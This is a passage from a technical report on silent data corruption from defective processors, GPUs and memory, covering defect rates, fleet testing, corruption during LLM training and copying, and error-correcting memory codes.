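Alibaba's rate is about a third of Meta's. The companies used different tests and counted different things (cores per machine at Google, processors at Alibaba), so the three figures agree about as well as one could expect. The rate also varies widely by processor model. Across nine designs at Alibaba, it ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000, and the highest is close to Meta's one in a thousand. Newer designs did not have lower rates than older ones.

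Not all of Alibaba's faulty processors had a chance to damage live data. The first two tests, run before a processor enters service, caught about a quarter of them. The 2023 paper also classes the reinstallation tests as pre-production. But *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects*, an extended version of the study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, explains that reinstallation happens after deployment, so many of the processors that failed those tests had probably already done live work. The share that could have corrupted live data is therefore between 0.35 and 2.65 per 10,000.

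### Which instructions fail, and when

Alibaba's engineers examined 30 of the faulty processors closely. Of these, 21 made calculation errors, and the other nine had trouble keeping data consistent when several cores shared it. The calculation errors affected integer arithmetic, floating-point arithmetic (which handles fractions) and vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. In one processor, the faulty instruction multiplied and added in a single step. Running a neural network consists largely of such multiplications and additions.

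A defective instruction fails only some of the time. On one processor, seven of the test programs used a defective instruction, but only two of them produced errors. Wang and colleagues found that the failing programs used such instructions several orders of magnitude more often than the others.

Heat also triggered errors. One processor failed a test only above 59°C, well within its normal range, and several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors. In six of the 27 processors the team had studied by 2023, the number of errors per minute rose exponentially with temperature. One core produced errors only while neighboring cores were busy. Those cores did not share the defective part, but they shared a cooling system with the bad core, so their work heated it.

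### Testing a fleet that is already at work

Operators look for defective cores by running calculations with known answers. Meta's Fleetscanner tests machines that are out of production for upgrades or repairs, while its Ripple runs very short tests alongside live work. The average Fleetscanner test took about a minute and the average Ripple test about 40 milliseconds, calculated from the totals in Dixit, Boyle and colleagues.

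For one family of processor defects, Fleetscanner found 93 percent of the cases that either tool detected, Ripple found 77 percent, and both found 70 percent. Fleetscanner alone found 23 percent because its tests are too long and disruptive to run alongside live work, as Ripple's do. Ripple alone found the remaining 7 percent because some defects appear when a core keeps switching between the test and its ordinary work, but never during a long uninterrupted test.

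Ripple found the shared 70 percent within 15 days, while Fleetscanner needed about six months to cover the whole fleet. Meta has since shortened the cycles to about 7 days for Ripple and 60 days for Fleetscanner.

These percentages leave out defects that both tools missed, which probably exist. Wang and colleagues traced some corruption to processors that had passed all 633 of Alibaba's tests. Those processors failed only when several threads competed for the same data in complicated ways. *SDCs in the Wild*, a study from ByteDance, reports that standard tests missed over 60 percent of the defective devices among graphics processors used to train AI models.

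More testing would help, but it takes machines away from paying work. Alibaba tested each processor every three months for an average of 10.55 hours. Most of that time was wasted, because 560 of the 633 tests found nothing in one group of tens of thousands of processors. Wang and colleagues designed a system called Farron that concentrates on the tests most likely to find errors, which cut the average to 1.02 hours. Farron also briefly slows a processor when it gets too hot, to prevent errors that occur only at high temperatures.

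### Why one in a thousand is not an error rate

"One device in a thousand" is a prevalence, like the share of people who have a disease. It includes no unit of time or number of bits, so it can't go into the formula as it stands. Dimitris Gizopoulos, a computer architect at the University of Athens, wrote on the blog Computer Architecture Today that the figure measures how many chips have a defect that can corrupt data, but that the number of corruptions per hour or day remains unknown.

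Getting from prevalence to c requires three more quantities. One is how often a defective core makes a mistake. In Alibaba's tests, the rate ranged from 0.01 errors a minute to hundreds, depending on the processor and the program, and it exceeded one a minute in about half of the combinations. The test programs were designed to provoke errors, so ordinary work should produce fewer. The only case from live service with published numbers had 26 errors in about four and a half hours, or roughly six an hour, all from one faulty processor.

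Even that lower rate is far above what engineers used to plan for. IBM's target for silent corruption in its Power4 processors was 114 FIT, or one error per processor in about a thousand years. If 3.61 processors in 10,000 each made six errors an hour, the average across all processors, good and bad, would be one error per processor every 19 days. This comparison is rough, since engineers noticed the Alibaba case because it produced so many errors. But Dixit and colleagues also concluded that silent errors in processors are orders of magnitude more common than models of particle strikes predict.

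The estimate also depends on how much of the work passes through the bad core. About half of Alibaba's faulty processors had only one bad core, which on a 16-core processor would handle about a sixteenth of the data if the work were spread evenly.

The time that a bad processor stays in service matters as well. Google replaces a processor once it detects a defect, and re-screens its machines when a much better test becomes available. Alibaba's regular tests found 0.348 faulty processors per 10,000 over 32 months. If each defect began at a random moment and the next quarterly test caught it, the average time in service was a month and a half. The share of processors with such a defect on a typical day would be

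0.348 × 10⁻⁴ × 1.5 ÷ 32 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in 600,000. The true share is certainly higher, because some of these processors had passed several rounds of tests before they failed one. The defects that survive testing longest are also likely to be the ones that rarely cause errors, so it would be too pessimistic to combine the longest time in service with the highest error frequency.

### From defective chips to corrupted results

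Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025), in *Veritas*, connected the number of defective chips to the number of corrupted results by simulating the defects. They modeled five server processors down to the individual logic gates of their arithmetic circuits. In each simulation, they held one gate's output at 0 or 1, ran a program, and compared the output with that of a fault-free run. The program gave the right answer, crashed, or finished with a wrong answer and no warning. They repeated this for about 225,000 simulated chips and 30 programs.

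Their equations can be condensed into one line:

**corrupted runs = N × d × (t ÷ L) × s**

N is the number of cores, d is the share that are defective, t is how long the cores work, and L is the length of one run of the program. s is the chance that a run on a defective core finishes with a silent error. It is an average over the core's arithmetic circuits, with more weight on the larger ones because they have more gates that could be faulty.

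The simulations showed that s depends heavily on the circuit and the program. Faults in integer adders caused the fewest silent errors, since programs often use the sums as memory addresses, and a wrong address usually causes a crash, whereas the results of vector instructions go mostly into the output. In tests on Meta's real processors, the circuits for vector floating-point multiplication produced about 1,400 to 4,600 times as many silent errors as the best integer adders.

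Chatzopoulos and colleagues published only relative rates, because chip makers and operators keep the true defect rates secret. Their results show that a design with fewer defective chips can still have a higher rate of corrupted runs. CPU B had 22 percent fewer defective chips than CPU E in Meta's data centers, but its estimated rate of corrupted runs was 19 percent higher, largely because it has more of the circuits where faults tend to go unnoticed.

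The simulated faults were also more severe than most real ones. A permanently stuck gate gives a wrong output whenever the correct output differs from the stuck value, whereas a slow transistor may do so only when the chip is hot. The simulated rates are therefore upper bounds.

### A worked estimate of c

Suppose that one processor spends an hour copying the terabyte model, decompressing each weight as it writes the new file. This is a single run, so the expected share of corrupted copies is d × s. *Veritas* counts a run as corrupted whether it has one wrong value or a million, so the estimate also needs m, the average number of wrong values in a corrupted copy:

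**c = d × s × m**

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.001 | Meta's prevalence, as if no defective processor had been found and replaced |
| s | 0.1 | an assumption that one defect in ten affects instructions that the copying software uses |
| m | 6 | one hour at the error rate of Alibaba's faulty processor in live service |

With these inputs, c = 0.001 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.0006 wrong values per copy, or about one for every 1,700 copies. If each wrong value counts as one change, dividing by the model's 8 × 10¹² bits gives 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ changes per bit per copy.

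The value of s is the least certain of the three because no one has published an absolute figure for it. It would be lower if the software moved the file without calculating anything, but probably not zero, since Google has seen defective cores corrupt data while simply loading and storing it. Compression is riskier than some other work. In simulations by Chatzopoulos and colleagues, faults in the integer adders caused almost 30 times as many silent errors in compression and hashing programs as in searching and sorting programs.

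The other inputs are uncertain too. Raising only the error frequency from 0.01 a minute, Alibaba's lowest test result, to 100 a minute raises c from 0.00006 to 0.6. Replacing Meta's prevalence with the optimistic one in 600,000 lowers c from 0.0006 to about 0.000001. The estimate of 0.0006 could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

At the DDR4 fault rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ per bit-day, the same model would collect about 0.00007 changes in an hour in unprotected memory and 0.05 in a month. The copying step therefore adds about nine times as many changes as an hour in memory, but about an eightieth as many as a month. Error-correcting memory will greatly reduce the memory figures but will not change c.

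### One bad core repeats its mistakes

Particles cause flips scattered across all the copies and weights, whereas a defective core causes errors concentrated in whatever it processes, and these errors often resemble each other. Google's engineers noticed that flips in pieces of text kept occurring at the same bit position, and they thought a software bug was unlikely to be the cause.

For each combination of a faulty processor and a test program, Wang and colleagues recorded which bits were wrong and looked for sets of positions that recurred in more than 5 percent of the errors. In 59 percent of the combinations they charted, most of the errors fit such a pattern. One processor always flipped the last bit of a byte in a particular test. Standard models of hardware errors assume that every bit is equally likely to flip, independently of the others, which is clearly wrong for defective cores.

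The position of a flipped bit affects how large the error is. In floating-point numbers, most flips hit the fraction and changed the value only a little, and half of the errors in 32-bit floating-point numbers were smaller than 2.7 percent. Errors in integers were larger, with 35 percent of those in 32-bit integers exceeding 100 percent of the correct value. The example model stores its weights as 8-bit integers, so it would not benefit much from the smaller errors seen in floating-point numbers.

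Wrong values can be distributed very differently across copies even when the average per copy is the same. The worked estimate of 0.0006 per copy gives 600 wrong values in a million copies. If particles had caused them, about 600 copies would have one changed weight each, and almost certainly no two would have the same change.

Now suppose that 100,000 processors make ten copies each. One processor in a thousand is defective, and one in ten of those has a defect that affects copying, which leaves ten processors. These make 100 damaged copies with about six wrong values each, and the other 999,900 copies are intact. If the defects are as consistent as the one on core 59, each processor makes the same six mistakes in all ten of its copies, so the million copies contain only about 60 distinct changes instead of 600. Remaking a damaged copy on the same processor would reproduce the errors, while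 a different processor would most likely produce a correct copy.

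## Silent errors while models are trained and run

A defective core that miscopies a finished model damages the copies it makes. A similar error during training can reach every copy, because training produces the file that people later copy.

### How a wrong gradient gets into the weights

Training repeats a short procedure, called a step, a very large number of times. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and predicts what comes next. The software then scores the predictions with a number called the loss, which is lower for better predictions. In the backward pass, it calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. A program called the optimizer then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The software periodically saves the weights to a file called a checkpoint, and the last checkpoint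 becomes the master copy.

Suppose a weight is 0.500, its gradient should be 0.02, and the optimizer subtracts a tenth of the gradient, so the weight should become 0.498. If a defective chip calculates the gradient as −0.02, the weight becomes 0.502 instead, and the next training step starts from that value. The error carries over into the checkpoint and every copy made from it.

Large models train on thousands of processors, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Usually several groups of processors hold identical weights, work on different text, and average their gradients before each update. Averaging dilutes a wrong gradient but also passes the error to every group. In a 2025 engineering post, Meta warned that corrupted gradients within the normal numerical range spread through the whole cluster. Training then appears to progress without the model improving, and engineers may take weeks or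 months to notice.

### What developers have disclosed

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days when Meta was training a model with 405 billion weights on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times, and 419 of those interruptions were unexpected. Meta attributed six of the unexpected ones, or 1.4 percent, to silent data corruption. That is one case every nine days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours if all the GPUs ran the whole time.

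*Gemini* (2023) reports a similar frequency, saying that silent corruption could be expected to affect training "every week or two". Google trained the largest Gemini model on several pods of 4,096 TPUs, its own AI chips, in more than one data center. Google's description of the infrastructure gives neither the total number of chips nor the length of the run, so the figure can't be converted into a rate per chip.

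Meta's six cases are probably an undercount, since a list of interruptions would omit corruption that never stopped the job. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for such corruption at ByteDance. Over 35 million GPU-hours of training, their monitoring system found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents had shown up as training failures. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. If the same proportion were visible at Meta, the six interruptions would imply about 30 more incidents that nobody noticed. This is a guess, because the two companies used different hardware and counted different things.

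All 18 incidents at ByteDance were reproducible on the same GPUs, so lasting defects rather than particle strikes caused them. They also became rarer as engineers removed the bad GPUs, falling from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a rate per training step, which is more useful here because the weights change once per step. Google trained this model on several pods of 8,960 chips each. Its software repeated about 0.25 percent of the steps because they looked suspicious, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, which is 0.015 percent of all steps, or about one in 6,700. Repeating the steps presumably kept most of these errors out of the final weights. Later copies would inherit the errors that never looked suspicious, which Google's figures don't include.

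### Simulating a GPU with one broken gate

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*) simulated a data-center GPU down to its individual logic gates to find out what kinds of wrong values a faulty GPU produces. To keep the task manageable, they simulated only two of the GPU's processing blocks. In each simulation they held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 and ran one of 63 small programs that add or multiply numbers. The project took over three million simulator-hours.

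In about 25,000 cases, the program finished with a wrong output and no warning. In another 28,000, the hardware reported an error or the program took more than twice its normal time. About 47 percent of the faults that had any effect were therefore silent. Tung and colleagues don't give an overall share for faults that had no effect, but it must be large. For one typical program, they discarded 78 percent of the candidate fault sites before simulating anything, because the program's data wouldn't exercise them.

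The silent cases produced about 600 million wrong values, or roughly 24,000 per case. Half were zeros that should have been other values. Only 1.01 percent were infinities or NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined operations such as 0 ÷ 0), which training software commonly checks for. Most of the remaining values had several flipped bits, whereas most errors in Alibaba's ordinary processors had only one.

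The usual alarm may work better than the 1 percent figure suggests, because that figure is a share of wrong values, not of faults. A single fault can produce thousands of wrong values, and one NaN among them is enough to set off the alarm. The simulations also didn't include training, so they can't show how many of the silent errors would have stayed in a model's weights.

### Putting errors into training runs

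Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied silent errors by training models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU. During matrix multiplications, their software flipped a chosen bit in an input and restored it immediately afterward, so only the result was wrong.

Their most detailed tests used the smallest model, which they trained for 1,000 steps with errors in about a tenth of them. Flipping a number's sign or the bits of its fraction did not measurably change the final loss, but flipping certain bits of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, raised the loss or produced NaN. For most combinations of bit and calculation, the loss stayed near that of an error-free run.

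The weights, however, differed from the error-free weights in every run. Some individual errors may have vanished, but no run escaped without a lasting change, and in most cases the loss would not have revealed it. Altenbernd and colleagues don't give percentages for the visible and unnoticed outcomes. They did vary how often the errors occurred, using one of the more sensitive calculations:

| Steps with an error | Final loss |
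|---|---|
| none | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| every step | 7.38 |

When silent errors occurred in one training step in 1,000, the loss was indistinguishable from normal. Google measured a rate several times lower for Gemini 2.5.

A longer test trained all three models for 10,000 steps, with an error about every 100 steps that lasted one to five steps. The errors raised the loss from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 in the middle one, and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. On average, each error set training back by 30 to 40 steps. This was a stress test, since the researchers had chosen the bits and calculations that did the most damage.

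A real defect stays in the same chip and can cause errors throughout training. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, modeled this with 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models, GPT-2 versions with 124 million and 355 million weights. They first simulated broken circuits in a GPU and recorded the patterns of wrong values that escaped its built-in checks. They then reproduced those patterns in one of the 16 GPUs used for training, at rates from one training step in 1,000 to every step.

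They judged each finished model by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. If the perplexity was within 1 percent of the normal value, they counted the model as unchanged, because error-free runs varied by about that much. Between 57 and 76 percent of the runs ended unchanged, depending on the model and the number format. The results for the smaller model were:

| Number format | Unchanged | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
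|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

These percentages exclude faults that had no effect or that the chip detected, because the researchers used only patterns from faults that had already become silent errors.

Errors can also persist in the weights of runs counted as "unchanged". In the runs whose weights Tyagi and colleagues tracked, the weights moved steadily away from those of the error-free run, although the distance stayed close to zero when errors occurred in 0.5 percent of steps or fewer. Some models with near-normal perplexity also scored lower on tests of reading and reasoning. Many of the unchanged runs therefore count as cases where errors stayed in the weights unnoticed, but Tyagi and colleagues don't report how many.

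The 8-bit format had the most crashes and almost no finished models that were visibly worse. A crash is better for keeping errors from being inherited, because engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and nobody copies the crashed model.

The two studies disagree about which calculations are most vulnerable. Altenbernd and colleagues found that nearly all the measurable harm came from errors in the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the weights' gradients did little, while errors in the forward pass often caused crashes. The results probably differ partly because Tyagi and colleagues averaged the gradients over 16 GPUs, which reduced the faulty GPU's contribution to a sixteenth, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues used only one GPU. The studies also injected different errors, with one flipping single bits in the inputs and the other inserting patches of wrong outputs.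 Both tested models far smaller than the largest ones, so their percentages may not apply to those.

### Repeating a step and comparing the bits

Monitoring the loss is an unreliable way to detect silent errors. It caught only 16 percent of the errors that ByteDance's engineers injected into training for *SDCs in the Wild*. A more reliable test is to repeat a training step from the same starting point and compare the results bit by bit. Two healthy machines should produce identical results, so even one differing bit is evidence of a fault.

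This only works if the computation is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same bits. Large training runs are not deterministic by default, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change from run to run. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

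A training cluster adds up gradients from thousands of GPUs, and the order can change if, for example, a network card fails and traffic takes another route. Two healthy runs then differ in their last few bits, so nobody can tell whether a small difference comes from rounding or a defect. In one of ByteDance's tests, increasing the number of GPUs from 64 to 128 changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

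ByteDance's engineers made training deterministic by fixing the random choices, the order of the additions and the pattern of network traffic. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent and cut debugging time by 70 percent. When training behaves oddly, their software splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares short fingerprints of the results that processors pass to each other. A mismatch points to a group of machines, and a more detailed replay identifies the defective GPU. The system had found 40 defective GPUs by the time the study was published.

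The comparison should use different hardware because a defect that causes an error every time will give the same wrong answer twice. Many defects are intermittent, though. When the engineers replayed the work that had exposed each bad GPU, the error returned anywhere from every time to about once in 100 million attempts. With an intermittent defect, repeating the calculation on the same GPU usually gives the right answer the second time, so the mismatch reveals the error. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculates them in the backward pass. Lei and colleagues' system compares the two sets of results, which takes almost no extra computation. Such comparisons caught 12 of the 18 incidents, and the whole system slowed training by 0.86 percent.

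Repeating every step would roughly double the computation needed for training, so developers usually repeat only the steps that look suspicious, which can miss small errors. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) is used to decide, before the optimizer updates the weights, whether to repeat a step. It flagged 71 percent of errors injected into the forward pass of a one-billion-weight Llama model, and 63 percent in a smaller Qwen model. When an error affected only ten values, those figures fell to 43 and 41 percent.

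If the detector flags an error in time, repeating the step can remove it completely. In the longer test by Altenbernd and colleagues, recomputing the suspicious steps brought the loss back to normal in all three models. Recomputing might work less well on real hardware, because the researchers switched off the errors during the repeat.

Another method compares the weights themselves. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training software that regularly hashes the weights held by each group of processors to check that they are still identical. This catches a GPU that applies an update wrongly, but it can miss a wrong gradient that entered the average, because every group receives the same wrong average and the weights still match. Altenbernd and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier proposal of this kind.

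The longer an error goes undetected, the more saved checkpoints it affects. ByteDance's engineers estimated that a GPU that visibly disturbed the loss in only one step out of 10,000 could contaminate ten or more checkpoints before anyone noticed.

### Comparing the errors with the intended changes

Training is meant to change the weights, so a hardware error adds to a large intended change. Meta's schedule for Llama 3 had 1.2 million steps, and each one can adjust every weight in the model. Harmless choices, such as the random starting weights, also affect the final weights. Altenbernd and colleagues trained the 60-million-weight model ten times from different starting weights, without any errors, and the final losses were almost the same, so there is no single correct set of weights for a hardware error to spoil.

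Counting changed bits is misleading because a single hardware error during training can change many weights. If one gradient is wrong at step 1,000, the model's predictions are slightly different at step 1,001, and so are the gradients computed from them. By the end, a large share of the weights may differ from those of an error-free run. Counting each changed bit as a mutation would repeat the confusion between faults and errors that inflated Google's memory figures. A better measure is the number of undetected corrupted steps in each training run.

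Training errors don't belong in the formula for U, which counts changes made while copying a finished model. They also don't make copies of the same trained file differ. They could add to the differences between separately trained models, but developers already make those models differ deliberately.

### Running a finished model

When people use a finished model, the processors only read its weights and write their results elsewhere. A defective GPU that multiplies a weight of 65 by 2 might write 131 instead of 130, but the weight is still 65.

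A wrong result can spoil the answer and can also enter the model's cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every word. One bad value there can affect the rest of the conversation, or later ones if the software saves it.

These errors can still do a lot of harm. Meta points out that a faulty device can give thousands of users wrong results and that the errors can bypass privacy rules. But moving the model to a healthy device stops the errors, because the stored file was never damaged.

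A computing error could overwrite a weight in a running copy if it sent a result to the wrong address, though reloading the stored file would restore the weight. ByteDance's engineers saw a related error during training, when a GPU miscalculated a position in a table and the program tried to read beyond the table's end.

Running a model therefore adds nothing to c, the number of wrong values written into a new copy, unless the operator also uses the running system to make new weights. Converting a model to a smaller number format writes a new file, so errors in the conversion count toward c. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the software scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights according to the scores. A corrupted answer can then affect the next update, which carries the error into the weights through training.

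## Subtracting what error-correcting memory repairs

Servers usually store extra check bits alongside their data, and the memory hardware uses them to repair most flipped bits before a program reads them. In the formula for U, e is the fraction of flips that the hardware neither repairs nor reports.

### How check bits locate a flipped bit

The simplest check is a parity bit, an extra bit set to 0 or 1 so that the total number of 1s is even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd, which reveals the error but not its position. In 1950 Richard Hamming of Bell Labs published a code that finds the position with several parity bits, which check overlapping groups of bits.

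The weight 65 is 01000001 in binary. To protect its first four bits, 0100, Hamming's code puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word and check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even.

| Group | Positions | Stored bits | After position 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 0, 1, 0 (even) | 1, 0, 0, 0 (odd) |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 (even) | 0, 0, 0, 0 (even) |
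| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 0 (even) | 1, 0, 0, 0 (odd) |

The last column shows the weight's second bit flipped, which would turn 65 into 1. Groups 1 and 4 now have odd totals, and 1 + 4 = 5, so the hardware flips position 5 back. The addition works because each position belongs only to the groups whose numbers add up to it. For example, position 6 is in groups 2 and 4, and position 7 is in groups 1, 2 and 4.

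This code cannot correct two flips. If positions 5 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 2 have odd totals, so the hardware flips position 3, which was correct. The weight is now 161, and later checks detect no error because every group has an even total.

One more parity bit, covering the whole word, prevents this. A single flip makes the overall total odd, while two flips leave it even. If the overall total is even but some groups are odd, the hardware reports an error without attempting a repair. Three flips make the total odd again, so the hardware can still treat them as a single flip.

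### The 72-bit word

The common version for servers applies the same idea to 64 data bits and 8 check bits. Engineers call it SEC-DED, for "single-error correction, double-error detection".

The 8 check bits can produce 256 patterns of passed and failed checks. An odd number of flips always produces one of 128 of these patterns, and 72 of those are the same patterns that single flips produce. In about 56 percent of triple flips, the hardware therefore changes a fourth bit and may log a successful correction. It detects the error in the rest.

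For larger errors that scramble a word at random, Buch, in *Error Detecting and Correcting Codes for DRAM Functional Safety*, derives the share that SEC-DED misses. One of the 256 patterns means "no error" and 72 mean "flip this bit", so the missed share is

(72 + 1) ÷ 2⁸ = 28.5 percent.

If the hardware used the same check bits only to detect errors, it would miss 1 in 256, or 0.4 percent. Correction keeps a machine running but makes some serious errors look like small ones. For a model's weights, detection alone would often be enough, because the operator can reload the file.

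### If every flip were independent

With independent flips, silent errors would practically never happen. Take the pessimistic rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit-day, at which the terabyte model collects 120 flips a day. Its 8 × 10¹² bits fill 1.25 × 10¹¹ words. Each 72-bit word contains 2,556 possible pairs of bits and 59,640 possible triples. If the hardware scrubs the memory once a day, so that single flips never last longer than that, the expected numbers are:

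double flips per day = 1.25 × 10¹¹ × 2,556 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸

triple flips per day = 1.25 × 10¹¹ × 59,640 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷

This is one double flip every 38,000 years, which the hardware would detect, and one triple flip every 110 trillion years. Even if every triple flip went undetected, e would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Scrubbing matters because the number of double flips grows with the square of the time between passes, and the number of triple flips with the cube. After a year without scrubbing, the model would have about a 1 percent chance of containing a double flip and a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a triple flip. Daily scrubbing is realistic, since it was the setting on Cielo, a Los Alamos supercomputer studied in *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues). More frequent scrubbing is also practical. *DUO* (Gong, Kim and colleagues)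 estimates that scrubbing about every 17 minutes would reduce memory throughput by less than 0.1 percent.

### Why real errors share a word

The calculation above is far too optimistic because one fault can damage many bits in the same word. Neighboring cells share circuits, such as the drivers that switch on part of a row, so one failed driver can make all the cells it serves return wrong values together. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that most errors in DDR5 chips stay within a small physical region but can affect up to 16 bits in a single access.

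For DDR4, Beigi and colleagues put the rate of faults that SEC-DED can't correct at 17.16 FIT per chip for one vendor and 22.94 for the other. For each vendor, that is about 24 percent of all faults. The calculation that assumes bit flips are independent gives six double flips for every ten billion raw flips, which is too low by a factor of about 400 million.

The 24 percent is probably somewhat high. Both figures equal the total fault rate minus the single-bit rate, so they include every multi-bit fault, even correctable ones. A fault in one column of a chip, for example, often puts only one wrong bit in each word, which SEC-DED can correct.

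Flips can also cluster without a broken circuit. Repeatedly reading one row of memory can disturb the charge in neighboring rows, an effect called read disturbance. *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) reports that up to five different cells in one row flipped over 10,000 measurements, even with a 10 percent safety margin. If several of those cells belong to the same word, the error can exceed what the code can handle.

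Permanent faults weaken the protection further. Scrubbing can't repair a stuck cell, and the code can correct only one error per word, so another flip in the same word makes the error uncorrectable. On the supercomputer Jaguar, Sridharan and Liberty found that a machine with a single-bit fault was 17 times as likely to have an uncorrected error as a machine with no fault. For faults that affected several banks, the large blocks into which a chip is divided, the factor was 350.

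### Surviving the loss of a whole chip

Stronger codes, called chipkill, can repair data even if a whole memory chip fails. The hardware spreads each word over many chips, so each chip supplies one small group of bits, called a symbol. The code can then correct any number of wrong bits within one symbol. Jaguar's memory modules had 18 chips each, 16 for data and two for check bits.

Two check symbols can repair a wrong data symbol, as an example with whole numbers shows. Suppose three chips store 5, 2 and 7. A fourth chip stores their sum, 14, and a fifth stores a weighted sum, (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (3 × 7) = 30. If the second chip fails and returns 9, the recomputed plain sum is 7 too high and the recomputed weighted sum is 14 too high. Dividing 14 by 7 gives 2, so the second chip is wrong, and subtracting 7 from 9 restores the 2. Real codes use special arithmetic that keeps the sums as short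 as the data, but the principle is similar.

Sridharan and Liberty measured the benefit of chipkill by checking whether SEC-DED could have corrected each error that Jaguar logged. They counted only the first uncorrectable error from each fault, since operators would have replaced the module after that. Chipkill reduced the rate of uncorrected errors by a factor of 42 compared with SEC-DED. Beigi and colleagues' estimates for DDR4 are even more favorable, with no uncorrectable errors from faults confined to one chip.

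Chipkill can still fail when faults in two chips overlap in the same word. Over 83 percent of the Jaguar machines with uncorrected errors had previously logged corrected errors from an existing fault, so replacing bad modules early would help prevent such failures.

When too many symbols are wrong, the hardware may detect the error or "correct" the word to another wrong value. *Unraveling codes* (2024) describes such miscorrection as a cause of silent corruption. For a basic chipkill code, *Addressing multiple bit/symbol errors in DRAM subsystem* (2019) uses 8 percent as an upper bound on the share of these failures that go undetected.

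### Correction inside the chip

DDR5 chips correct errors internally, using 8 check bits for every 128 data bits. This mainly helps manufacturers sell chips that have a few weak cells. It doesn't replace scrubbing, because the chips correct data only when reading it out. The regular refresh, which tops up the charge in each cell, bypasses the correction circuits.

A second layer of correction can make some errors worse. If two bits flip, the chip may wrongly change a third and pass on a triple error. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that this happens to about 45 percent of double flips, and that a SEC-DED code outside the chip then miscorrects about 55 percent of the resulting triples. About a quarter of double flips would therefore become silent errors, whereas SEC-DED alone would have detected all of them. At the earlier rate of 7 × 10⁻⁸ double flips a day, this gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ silent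 errors a day, about 700 million times the rate of triple flips. That is still only one every 150,000 years, so faults that damage several bits at once remain the larger problem.

DDR5's designers added a rule that confines any wrong correction to the small region where the original error occurred, so an outer chipkill code can treat the combined error as one bad symbol.

Chipkill can't spread a word over several chips in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because each channel gets all its data from a single chip. Kim and colleagues describe how HBM4, the newest generation they cover, instead adds 4 bytes of check data inside the chip for every 32 bytes of data. The check data can repair any damage within one aligned group of 16 bits.

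Another 2 bytes let the processor check the data it receives. Most systems use them for a cyclic redundancy check, a checksum that detects errors but doesn't repair them. It misses about 0.002 percent of errors, compared with 0.4 percent for SEC-DED in the same space. The processor's check is necessary because the chip can't correct errors that arise after the data leaves its correction circuits. In a field study of HBM3 that Kim and colleagues cite, many errors still reached the processor, and they probably arose in the vertical wires through the stack or the connections outside it.

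### What the protection on AI chips leaves out

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studies Delta, a supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. SEC-DED covers the memory of all three models and their caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data.

The 848 A40s and A100s logged 32 double-bit errors in 855 days, or about one per 540,000 GPU-hours. Most occurred while operators were still testing the system. After a double-bit error, the GPU tries to replace the damaged row with a spare. If that fails, an A100 or H100 can end the programs that were using the bad address and stop using that part of memory. These measures kept the GPU usable after about 71 percent of the double-bit errors.

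Detecting an error does not prevent damage if nobody acts on it. Four GPUs had "uncontained" errors, where the hardware detected damaged data but failed to stop it from spreading. One of these episodes lasted 17 days, with over a million error reports, because no monitoring system prompted the operators to reset the GPU. A model saved from that machine could have inherited the errors.

Error-correcting codes mostly don't cover arithmetic, so wrong results from a defective core count toward c, not e. Cui and colleagues found little public information on how GPUs protect parts other than memory, caches and the links between GPUs.

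Error correction may not cover every bit of a protected part. In the processors of Hopper, a supercomputer in Oakland, one bit in each address label of the second-level cache had only parity protection. Sridharan and colleagues found that these labels produced half as many uncorrected errors as the first-level cache's labels, which had no error correction.

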